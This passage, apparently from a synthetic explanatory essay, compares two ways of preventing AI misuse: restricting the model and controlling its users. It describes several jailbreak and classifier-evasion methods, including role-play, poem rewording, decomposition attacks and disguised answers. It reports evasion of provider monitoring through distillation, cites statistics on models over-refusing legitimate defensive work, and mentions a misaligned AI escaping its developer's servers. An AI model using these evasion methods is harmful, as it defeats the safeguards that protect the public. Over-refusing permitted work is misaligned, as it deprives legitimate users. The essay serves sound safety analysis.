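# Preventing AI misuse by restricting the model or by controlling its users

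## The two kinds of safeguard and what each one acts on

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, against the wishes of the company that built it. Developers can prevent it in two broad ways, by limiting what the system will do for anyone or by deciding who may use it and acting against people who abuse it. Large developers generally combine the two, and the balance depends on the model, the danger and the customers they serve.

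The two approaches differ in how they handle a *dual-use request*, which is harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), which proposes releasing sensitive answers only to people with verified credentials, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this as part of routine work, and someone planning harm might ask it in the same words as a step towards a virus that the immune system fails to detect.

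*Model restriction* limits what the AI system will produce or do, whoever is asking. In the protein question, either both people get the answer or neither does. *User control* acts on the person or organisation, by deciding who gets access, on what terms, and with what consequences. It allows a provider to answer the researcher and turn the other person away, as long as the provider can tell them apart.

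Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, explains the reasoning behind model restriction. The model should imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and pick the response that works best as a policy for all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed, most senders are curious or worried about safety, the information is easy to find, and answering is probably fine. Other tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million could do harm with the result. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse content that would give real help towards mass killing, even when the person asking is probably doing vaccine research. The model typically cannot verify who is writing, so Anthropic accepts that Claude will refuse some honest researchers.

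Both approaches assume a person who intends harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, calls this misuse and distinguishes it from *misalignment* by who has the bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do something harmful that its developer does not want, whereas a misaligned system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper also lists mistakes and structural risks, which involve no adversary. According to the paper, examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, while misuse can be judged only from the setting in which people use the model. The categories overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it escape its developer's servers.

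### From sign-up to real-world harm

Developers can apply some safeguards before releasing a model. They can withhold training data, such as documents on weapons development, so that the model never learns from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates this as effective at making models resist misuse, though with continuing doubts about robustness. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, is more cautious. A model may assemble a dangerous ability from harmless-looking material, and a user can paste the missing knowledge into the conversation. Removing everything about pathogens would also remove the help that vaccine researchers need.

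*Refusal training* means training a model to decline requests judged harmful. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good refusals, or reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. This makes the model less likely to use its knowledge to answer harmful requests, but doesn't remove that knowledge. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that most of the effect comes from changes to the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response, which suggests a fairly shallow defence. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its restrictions, for example by presenting the request as role-play. A *universal jailbreak* works for a whole class of harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it for different questions.

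Customers accept terms of use when they sign up. These terms restrain only people who intend to follow them, but they give the provider grounds for closing an account later. They can also shape the technical safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers turn a rule for users, such as the ban on using a model for malicious cyber attacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent such use.

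The provider may then ask for proof of identity. A *know-your-customer (KYC) check*, a practice borrowed from banking, is a provider's check of a customer's identity and sometimes of ownership and purpose. Banks ask for government-issued identification, compare names with lists of known or suspected terrorists and, for riskier corporate customers, may trace every beneficial owner. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* sets lighter requirements. An individual presents a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie; someone verifying for an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. A passport can establish who is asking about surface proteins, but it is not evidence of their purpose.

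Identity can also determine an account's access tier, meaning which models and functions it may use. *Verified access* means looser model restrictions for users who have proved who they are or what work they do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and that the company lifts some safeguards on Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

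Once the user types a question, a *classifier*, a separate and usually smaller AI system, reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a *fallback*, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which has less biological ability. OpenAI may hold back a response while it runs a further check, then release or withhold it. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice of such a check does not in itself mean that the company has found a violation.

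Classifiers and refusal training both produce *over-refusal*, the blocking of legitimate requests. Anthropic accepted some over-refusal of biology work on Fable 5 because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. That decision would be harder to defend for requests whose worst outcome was a nuisance.

After the model has answered, the provider can still monitor the account for patterns that no single message reveals. *Account enforcement* means warning, limiting, banning or reporting a user based on what the account has done. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the GPT-4 period, distinguishes such measures from purely preventive ones and describes how a user who keeps triggering a filter may get a warning, then reduced access, then a ban. For some violations, OpenAI sends a warning first and permanently closes the account if the problem continues. The user can appeal. Discussing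 a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to closure. Anthropic bans users who repeatedly break its rules, even if they have passed an identity check.

In the most serious cases, the provider reports the user to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes deliberately flexible referral criteria, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a conversation with ChatGPT. Flexible criteria catch more real threats than a checklist would, and they rely more on reviewers' judgement.

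Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a model usually has more to do before they can cause harm, and other institutions may stop them first. Most leading DNA synthesis companies, for example, screen orders against lists of controlled pathogens. Criminal law is another barrier. Shah and colleagues observe that societies already prevent most deliberate, severe harm because the police stop some attacks and the threat of prison deters most people from attempting others. AI could weaken both protections by giving more people the expertise to do serious damage and by helping them avoid detection.

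Much of this path is unavailable with an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer has no account to suspend and no server on which to run a classifier. The effects of withheld data and refusal training remain in the downloaded model, but the new owner can retrain it. Clifford judged that refusal training is relatively trivial to reverse in that setting, and that filters can be disabled by changing a few lines of code. Criminal law still applies to whatever the person does with the model.

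### How the two kinds differ

| | Model restriction | User control |
|---|---|---|
| **Information it works from** | The text: the request, the answer and the conversation around them, including anything the user claims | The person or organisation: identity, affiliation, stated purpose and history of use |
| **When it acts** | In training, then at each request | At sign-up or on application for more access, then after a pattern of use has emerged |
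| **Who bears the cost of an error** | Too strict: everyone with a legitimate reason to make that request. Too lax: the victims of the harm | Too strict: the person or organisation wrongly shut out. Too lax: the victims of the harm |
| **What it needs from the provider** | Control over training and, for classifiers, over the servers that run the model | Accounts tied to real people, usage records, staff to review cases and a route for appeals |
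| **What is left once someone bypasses it** | The account and its record, if the provider kept one; the answer itself is beyond recall | Whatever the model still refuses to do for that account |

Most of the other differences between the two kinds of safeguard follow from the information each one uses. Shah and colleagues list six things that a misuse detection system could use: the user's prompt, the model's initial response, the earlier part of the conversation, the user's past conversations, other users' past conversations, and background information about the user. Pure model restriction uses only the current conversation. The user writes half of that conversation and, as Wybitul points out, can invent whatever context seems likely to help. A user can claim to be a vaccine researcher in one sentence. A user's history and background are harder to fabricate, but collecting them raises privacy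 concerns and inconveniences every honest customer.

The two kinds of safeguard also differ in how their errors affect users. A classifier that is too sensitive to virology slightly inconveniences thousands of people, who can still use the model for everything else, while a mistaken ban affects one customer, who may lose the whole service. A provider that tracks only its error rate will miss this difference, because a wrongful ban and a wrongly blocked message each count as one false positive.

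The last row of the table shows the main reason to use both kinds of safeguard. The model can still refuse requests from someone who passes an identity check with borrowed documents, and a person who gets around the refusals may still leave records that can be traced. This protection is weaker where a provider has loosened the model for trusted users, because someone who steals one of their accounts also faces fewer refusals. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers require users with enhanced access to follow good security practice. It is hard to establish how often people defeat either kind of safeguard in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on real-world effectiveness as limited, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

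### When one safeguard does both jobs

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts safeguards into five groups that do not map neatly onto these two kinds. *Capability limitation* covers attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and *behavioural alignment* covers refusal training and related methods; both are model restriction. *Access control* is mostly user control, through identity checks, tiers and staged release, but it also includes limits on what a model can reach, such as running it in an isolated environment without network access. *Supporting ecosystem* measures, such as sharing threat information with governments, strengthen other people's defences and belong to neither kind. *Detection and intervention* can fall under either kind, because the same detector can trigger responses ranging from blocking an answer, to ending a session or calling in a human reviewer,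 to contacting law enforcement.

A classifier restricts the model when it blocks a single message, but it becomes a way to control users when the provider counts its flags against an account and acts on the total.

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, describes how OpenAI handles repeated requests involving risky biological and chemical activity on GPT-5 and later models. A classifier sorts requests by level of risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

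OpenAI's customer may be a company with many thousands of users of its own, and OpenAI does not know who they are. OpenAI addresses this with the *safety identifier*, a stable code that the company attaches to each user's requests, preferably scrambled so that it contains no personal details. OpenAI can then block one user without blocking the rest. According to the guide, OpenAI cannot currently lift a block on an individual identifier. But a blocked user can easily get around it if the company lets them open a new account, and OpenAI leaves it to the company to prevent this.

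According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its most capable cybersecurity models, OpenAI can temporarily suspend an entire organisation's access if suspicious activity exceeds a threshold and there are no user identifiers. With identifiers, it may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating these systems and that they may sometimes flag legitimate defensive work.

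Under a zero-data-retention agreement, OpenAI does not keep an organisation's data in the usual way. These organisations face the same thresholds and suspensions as others, but OpenAI also blocks their suspicious requests one at a time, sometimes partway through an answer. OpenAI does not explain the difference. A plausible reason is that a provider with fewer past records to review has to decide more at the moment of the request, and so relies more on restricting the model.

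## Deciding which side should carry the restriction

When a provider has no record of the user, it has to decide from the request alone. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this is rarely enough, because the harm in a request usually depends on what the person does with the answer, which the model cannot see.

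### Whether a model can judge a request

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into opening a malicious file or giving away a password. The email itself may say only that a project deadline is close and that the details are in the attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the attacker does not need to show the model. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails, which would also stop marketing staff from using it to write theirs.

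Narayanan and Kapoor found the same difficulty in biology and in disinformation. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials, grow cells and avoid infection, and most of the questions that come up are ordinary bioengineering questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones, so even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help a propagandist.

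In these examples, the attacker gets something useful without a jailbreak, while the model behaves as its developer intended. This misuse would therefore remain possible even if developers eventually fix jailbreaks. Training the model to be more suspicious would not supply the missing context. The model would refuse more innocent requests, and attackers could still ask for things that look innocent.

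Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted the main defences to be downstream, at the point where an attacker tries to use what the model has produced. Against phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Such defences are neither model restriction nor user control, but between those two, they favoured user control. An analyst reviewing an account may have hundreds of queries to examine, and sometimes a real attack to compare them with, such as a disinformation campaign that used the model's text. The threat of suspension or prosecution may also deter people. They acknowledged that developers had published too little to show how well such monitoring worked.

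They granted two exceptions. A model should refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and it should not reproduce copyrighted text that it has memorised. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images too, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because this would hinder legitimate users much less than blocking all emails.

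Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the wider system or the setting in which people use it. He wrote that finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either option do not help. Developers' practice fits this view. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a survey by the AI governance research institute GovAI, covers two safeguards applied to the model itself (filtering the training data and further training afterwards), two applied during use (monitoring and access control), and tests before release.

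The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor allowed exceptions and did not say that training models to refuse was useless. The two sides still differ on how many dangerous requests resemble the phishing email and how many resemble the abuse images. Phishing best supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the harmful and harmless outputs can be identical and the legitimate use is enormous. Biology supports them less well. In 2024 they could say that information on creating pathogens was readily available online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. By 2025 Wybitul could cite a study in which leading models outscored 94% of expert virologists on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up in the lab. A model with that knowledge can help with the laboratory work too, and a developer can block the most specialised questions without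 blocking all of bioengineering.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. This time they described a whole phishing campaign, from searching social media for targets to using the stolen passwords, and argued that no single step need look malicious. The purpose is visible only in the attacker's own software, which joins the steps together. They considered giving the model much more information about each user so that it could judge intent. They rejected this because it would break the security principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access it needs, and would create a store of personal data that could be stolen. They accepted that refusals somewhat hinder casual attackers.

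AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, complicate this argument. An attacker who gives an entire campaign to one agent also gives it the context that shows what the campaign is for. The attacker can avoid this by dividing the work among separate conversations or accounts, but then has to plan the work and combine the results, which the agent would otherwise have done. So a model's refusals may stop people who lack the skill to divide the task, even if they don't stop more skilled attackers.

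The two sides did not continue their exchange directly. O'Keefe turned to the behaviour of the system itself, and in May 2025 his newsletter announced a paper he had written with three co-authors on designing AI that follows the law. Narayanan and Kapoor's next major critic on this point was the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology. By their account, Thompson thought AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify government limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. They preferred to use that time to build resilience, for example by helping schools, hospitals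 and power companies find weaknesses in their own software.

By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan thought they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that urgent action was warranted because widespread AI-driven attacks might soon be possible. This makes a delay of a few months more valuable than their earlier essays implied. It doesn't affect the argument about missing context, because a more capable model has no more information about who is using it.

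*The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI safety as a whole. It argues for rules on how people use AI and on its consequences, because hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible. But its opening example is Anthropic's agents exploiting flaws in government websites. Checking the customer's identity would do little to prevent that, because the failure is in the system's own behaviour.

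### Attackers who can go elsewhere

The security specialist Eric Rescorla makes a different case against relying on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with requests that look innocent, but Rescorla (2026) argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that a sophisticated user can also get openly harmful material. He calls the safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective". Requests are hard to check against a policy because people can word them in endless ways, and a model may respond differently to the same words on different occasions. He cites researchers who got past several models' restrictions by rewriting harmful requests as poems. Developers may eventually make jailbreaking hard, but he does not expect this soon, if ever.

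His second reason would hold even if they succeeded. Sophisticated users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with little loss of ability. Uncensored versions of popular models are already widely available, and nobody can recall them. He thinks safeguards on hosted models at best push these attackers towards open-weight models, where they must supply their own computing power and accept somewhat weaker results. He concludes that governments should concentrate on the downstream effects of misuse. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, makes the same judgement, saying that no method of preventing harmful use is foolproof.

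If Rescorla is right, restricting a hosted model has some value, but a limited amount. Against a capable attacker, the restriction blocks only what the best open-weight model cannot do. He estimates that the leading Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, have historically lagged the leading models by around six months to a year, though some recent releases compete with the leaders on certain tasks. If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, those months give defenders time to repair them. But if open-weight models can already write a convincing scam email, a hosted model's refusal to write one does very little to stop a skilled fraudster.

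User control has the same limit. Someone who fails an identity check can download the same open-weight model as someone whose request was refused. Skilled users can also hide from a provider that watches accounts. Rescorla gives the example of *distillation*, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had hidden the source of their queries behind networks of intermediary computers and mixed the queries with harmless ones. It attributed more than 3 million exchanges with its models to one of these laboratories, Moonshot AI. Even that many would be hard to spot in the traffic of a major provider, given that OpenAI was reportedly handling over 2 billion queries a day in 2025. An attacker who needs only a handful of answers would be much harder to detect.

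### The misuse-use trade-off

If neither kind of safeguard can stop everyone, a provider needs a way to decide when one is still worth using. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) observes that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. The paper calls this the *misuse-use trade-off* and breaks it into two ratios.

The *value ratio* compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use, before anyone intervenes:

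value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a legitimate use)

The *targetedness ratio* measures how well a safeguard separates the two:

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught legitimate use)

The case for intervening is stronger the higher the product of the two. If the product is above 1, the harm the safeguard prevents outweighs the benefit it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it and any loss of privacy. The second half of the targetedness ratio, the loss to legitimate users, is easy to overlook. These users lose less from a fallback to a less capable model than from a refusal, so a fallback improves the ratio even if the classifier makes just as many mistakes.

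Removing a capability for everyone makes sense only if the capability does more harm than good overall. Complete removal affects misuse and legitimate use equally, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and the decision depends on the value ratio alone. Anderljung and Hazell give the examples of DeepNude, an application built to remove the clothes from pictures of people, and models designed to remove the hidden marks that identify AI-generated images. For capabilities with more legitimate use, the provider needs a safeguard that can distinguish that use from misuse, and information about the user is one of the few things that can improve such a safeguard.

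Anderljung and Hazell define capability restrictions broadly, including identity checks and limits on who may buy computing power as well as filters and altered training data. They contrast these with later measures, which reduce the harm after someone has misused a system or punish the person responsible. Later measures can usually be based on more facts, including what the person did with the output, and societies rely on them for most crimes. The case for acting earlier is stronger when later measures don't work well enough, the harm is very large, or the restriction hardly affects legitimate users.

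Their example of toxins meets the first two. In 2021 two researchers reversed the setting that made a drug-discovery program penalise toxicity. Within a few hours on a 2015 laptop, the program listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. A society can do little to protect itself once someone releases such a substance. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that providers keep such programs on their own servers, block results above a set level of toxicity, log who produced what, and let researchers who work on antidotes apply for an exception. This combines a general restriction with an exemption for people the provider has checked. Anderljung and Hazell expected controls on chemical suppliers to matter even more, since a list of molecules does no harm unless someone makes one of them.

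For targeted phishing, Anderljung and Hazell reach nearly the opposite conclusion. A filter would have difficulty distinguishing a fraudulent email from a marketing one, a point Narayanan and Kapoor made a year later. Anderljung and Hazell therefore propose that providers log suspicious requests and investigate or limit users who repeatedly produce text suited to fraud. Judging users on a pattern of many messages catches fewer innocent people than judging each message separately, which improves the targetedness ratio.

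### Wybitul's access controls

Wybitul proposes giving sensitive answers only to people with verified credentials, which would apply this kind of targeting to each request.

The provider begins by dividing sensitive knowledge into *content categories*, with help from specialists in each field. Existing rules mostly list whole organisms or chemicals, which is too coarse. The specialists would have to split the handling of a dangerous pathogen into components, such as buying, growing and purifying it and operating the equipment, and then judge how often each component serves a harmless purpose. Wybitul finds the Chemical Weapons Convention somewhat encouraging because its schedules already cover the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves. He accepts that some dangerous projects may be harder to divide this way because every part of them is also essential to harmless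 work.

The provider then decides which credential each category requires. In his biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone. Protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require proof of identity, which a commercial service can check for less than $2 per user. The question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. An identity check mainly deters misuse and leaves a trail for investigators. A certificate is evidence that someone has been trained to handle dangerous material and is backed by an institution.

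The third part is a check that runs as the model produces an answer. The system classifies the answer and looks up whether the user holds the credential for that category. If it classifies the answer as restricted with high confidence and the user lacks the credential, it refuses and lists the verification that would unlock the answer. In uncertain cases, it might let the model finish, keep a fuller record and run a further safety review before showing the answer to the user.

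Wybitul considers three ways to recognise the category. A provider could train separate models with different knowledge. These would be very hard to trick, but the provider would have to maintain perhaps dozens of versions. It could instead attach classifiers to a single model, as some companies already do, although an attacker may exploit the gap in ability between a small classifier and the large model it monitors. The third way, which exists only in theory, is to store the knowledge of each restricted subject in its own module inside the model. An attacker who kept the module switched off to avoid detection would also lose access to that knowledge.

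The main security benefit of Wybitul's system is protection against *decomposition attacks*, in which someone breaks an obviously harmful question into a series of ordinary-looking ones. A conventional model refuses the harmful question but answers the ordinary-looking ones. The system blocks the sensitive questions among them by default, so an attacker needs a credential and cannot rely on clever wording alone. Legitimate users also benefit, as long as the system asks for verification only where the model would otherwise have refused. They can then prove their credentials and get an answer instead of having to accept the refusal, as they do now.

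If the provider also restricts subjects that are currently open, some legitimate users will be worse off. To estimate how many, Wybitul imagined a very crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens. He used 1 million anonymised conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, which Anthropic had sorted by topic. He counted topics whose descriptions contained terms such as "virus", "genom" or "infect", and excluded some false matches, such as those about nutrition. The remaining topics made up 0.85% of requests. The same method gave 2.98% for biology of any kind. For comparison, he cites one set of Anthropic's classifiers that wrongly refused around 0.5% of requests.

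The 0.85% figure is useful as a rough ceiling for one subject on one consumer service. A provider that also covered chemistry and cybersecurity would affect more requests. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the burden would fall, since most people would never encounter the check while a virologist might encounter it with almost every question. The sample also leaves out companies and laboratories that connect their own software to the model, where specialist work may be more common.

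The framework was untested when Wybitul proposed it, and he describes it as high-level. It would link people's real identities to their sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and damaging leaks. Some countries do not issue the certificates it relies on, so it could shut out competent researchers because of where they work. Wybitul suggests that providers approve these researchers manually until a better arrangement exists. That would help, but providers would again face the difficulty of judging a stranger's purpose, and impostors would have another way to try to gain access.

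### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 sensitive requests, each from a different person, and 100 of them are malicious. Every number in this example is invented. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. The classifier is very accurate by ordinary standards, but more than 99% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong, because malicious users are so rare.

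Now suppose the provider lets blocked users verify themselves, and this lets through 80% of the legitimate requests and 2 of the 95 malicious ones. About 8,000 more people get their answers, but there are also 2 more misuses. Verification is worthwhile if those 2 misuses do less harm than the 8,000 or so answers do good.

| Policy | Legitimate requests answered | Misuses that get through | Best policy if one misuse does as much harm as this many legitimate answers do good |
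|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 999,900 | 100 | Fewer than about 22 |
| Block flagged requests, but let users verify | About 997,900 | 7 | About 22 to 4,000 |
| Block flagged requests for everyone | About 989,900 | 5 | About 4,000 to 198,000 |
| Refuse all sensitive requests | 0 | 0 | More than about 198,000 |

The boundaries come from comparing each policy with the next. Moving from answering everything to blocking with verification loses about 2,000 legitimate answers and prevents 93 misuses, or about 22 answers lost for each misuse prevented. Removing the verification route loses a further 8,000 answers and prevents 2 more misuses, or 4,000 answers lost for each. Refusing everything loses the remaining 989,900 answers and prevents the last 5 misuses.

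The best choice depends on how severe the harm could be, even if the accuracy of the classifier and the identity check stays the same. If the worst result of a misuse is a nuisance, the provider should answer. If it is a serious but limited crime, such as a break-in to one company's network, verification may well be the best choice. If it could be an epidemic, the provider may be right to block thousands of honest researchers to stop two people, and for the most dangerous material it may be right to refuse everyone.

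The answer also depends on how well verification works. If 20 of the 95 malicious users, instead of 2, got through with stolen or borrowed credentials, verification would stop being worthwhile once the harm equaled the value of about 400 legitimate answers, instead of 4,000. A good fallback also weakens the case for verification. If the less capable model gave blocked users half the value of a full answer and gave attackers nothing useful, the limit would fall from 4,000 to about 2,000, because verified users would have less to gain.

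A real provider would know these quantities much less exactly. It cannot count malicious users it never notices, and attackers who fail once can reword the request or open another account. The example also counts every successful misuse as extra harm, although some attackers would have found the same answer in an open-weight model.

### Questions that decide a case

A provider deciding where to put a restriction can start by asking whether the output is harmful no matter who receives it. If it is, the model should refuse everyone. Sexual images of children are the clearest case. For a dual-use request, the provider should consider whether it can tell legitimate users from malicious ones.

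It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. Account enforcement often begins only after someone has misused the model, which may be acceptable for fraud. Anderljung and Hazell point out that American law lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, which limits the victim's loss and gives banks a reason to invest in security. Nobody can reverse the release of a pathogen, so for harms like this the provider has to act before the model answers, by restricting the model or checking the user, and should tolerate many more mistaken refusals.

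Controlling users also requires identifying them and tracking their requests. A provider that reaches people only through another business, or that keeps no record of their requests, has to restrict the model more, which means refusing some requests it would answer if it knew who was asking.

All of this assumes that the model stays on the provider's servers. If the developer is considering letting anyone download the weights, it has to address misuse before release, either by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model or by not publishing the weights.

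## Restricting what a hosted model will do

As long as a model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can combine refusal training with classifiers. Both can stop misuse before harm occurs, and they apply to every user from the first message, including someone who has just signed up under a false name.

### What refusal training teaches

Developers cannot list every harmful request in advance, so refusal training relies on the model to extend what it has learned to new requests. This can work well on average and still fail against a determined user. OpenAI cut GPT-4's rule-breaking responses by 82%, according to Clifford, but users jailbroke the model within 24 hours of its release.

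Developers respond with *adversarial training*, which means collecting or inventing attacks that work and training the model to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. Nearly all leading models go through this training, but attackers still find new ways past it.

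Attacks have become somewhat less successful. In an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) used developers' own figures to show that attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time against models from 2024 and 2025. The figure measures *prompt injection*, in which an attacker typically plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, so it is only a rough guide to how often users could jailbreak the same models.

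The harmless requests a model refuses are good evidence of what it has learned. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 legitimate prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, counting vague or watered-down answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Newer models may behave differently.

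The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading system logs. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict the refusals, scoring each attempt on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on alarming words and claims of authorisation scored only 0.57, so a simple list of forbidden words does not explain the refusals. Predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. They concluded that the models refuse requests whose overall meaning is close to that of harmful ones, though exactly what the models had learned is still unknown. This hurts defenders because a question about how to stop an attack is close in meaning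 to one about how to carry it out.

### Context that anyone can invent

In the competition, explaining the reason for a request made the models more likely to refuse it. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned their role or authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the prompts to remove these statements, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the statements seem to account for much of the difference. The models refused half of the prompts that contained both an alarming word and a claim of authorisation.

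Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them falsely. That distrust is reasonable, because a model that accepts the claim will also help people who lie, such as the attackers who presented parts of a hacking campaign to Anthropic's Claude Code as defensive work. But if the model ignores the claim or counts it against the user, it turns away real defenders.

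*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical substance instead of its stated purpose. The criteria are how much the answer contributes to an attack, how much damage it could do, how technically complex it is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. Each organisation could decide how to weigh these factors. A user's explanation would not affect the decision, whether it was true or a cover story. The framework could make refusals more consistent and stop providers from banning whole topics that defenders need.

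### How a classifier decides

A classifier scores each piece of text for how harmful it appears, and the provider blocks anything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) measured this trade-off on simulated traffic. Stricter settings on the monitor raised the share of attacks caught from 66% to 85% and the share of innocent conversations blocked from 1.5% to 4.3%.

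A provider can set a classifier's threshold by first deciding how many legitimate users it is willing to block. In its published tests, Anthropic set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many attacks got through. Using the same refusal rate makes the classifiers comparable, since any of them would catch more attacks if it blocked more users.

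An *input classifier* checks the user's prompt and can block it before the model writes anything. An *output classifier* checks the model's answer, so it can catch harmful material even when the prompt looked innocent. If it checks the answer while the model is writing, the user can start reading sooner, but the answer may stop partway through.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier of each kind. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that describes which content is harmful and which is acceptable, and used it to generate artificial training examples. When a new threat appears, the company can revise the document and generate new examples. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its practical use.

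### Anthropic's later classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked this design and found two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only next to the prompt. Neither classifier checked the prompt and the answer together, so each could miss the attack.

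These attacks also made the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. Its score fell from the usual 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. A restriction can therefore hinder an attacker who gets past it, although the gap between the two scores suggests that a better attack might reduce the model's performance less.

Their solution was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust than the older pair but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it that reads all the traffic and passes on roughly the most suspicious tenth. This first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

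The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a *linear probe*, which reuses the model's own calculations. As a model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to produce a harm score. For one mid-sized model, the researchers estimated that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that a single alarming word is less likely to trigger it.

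When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

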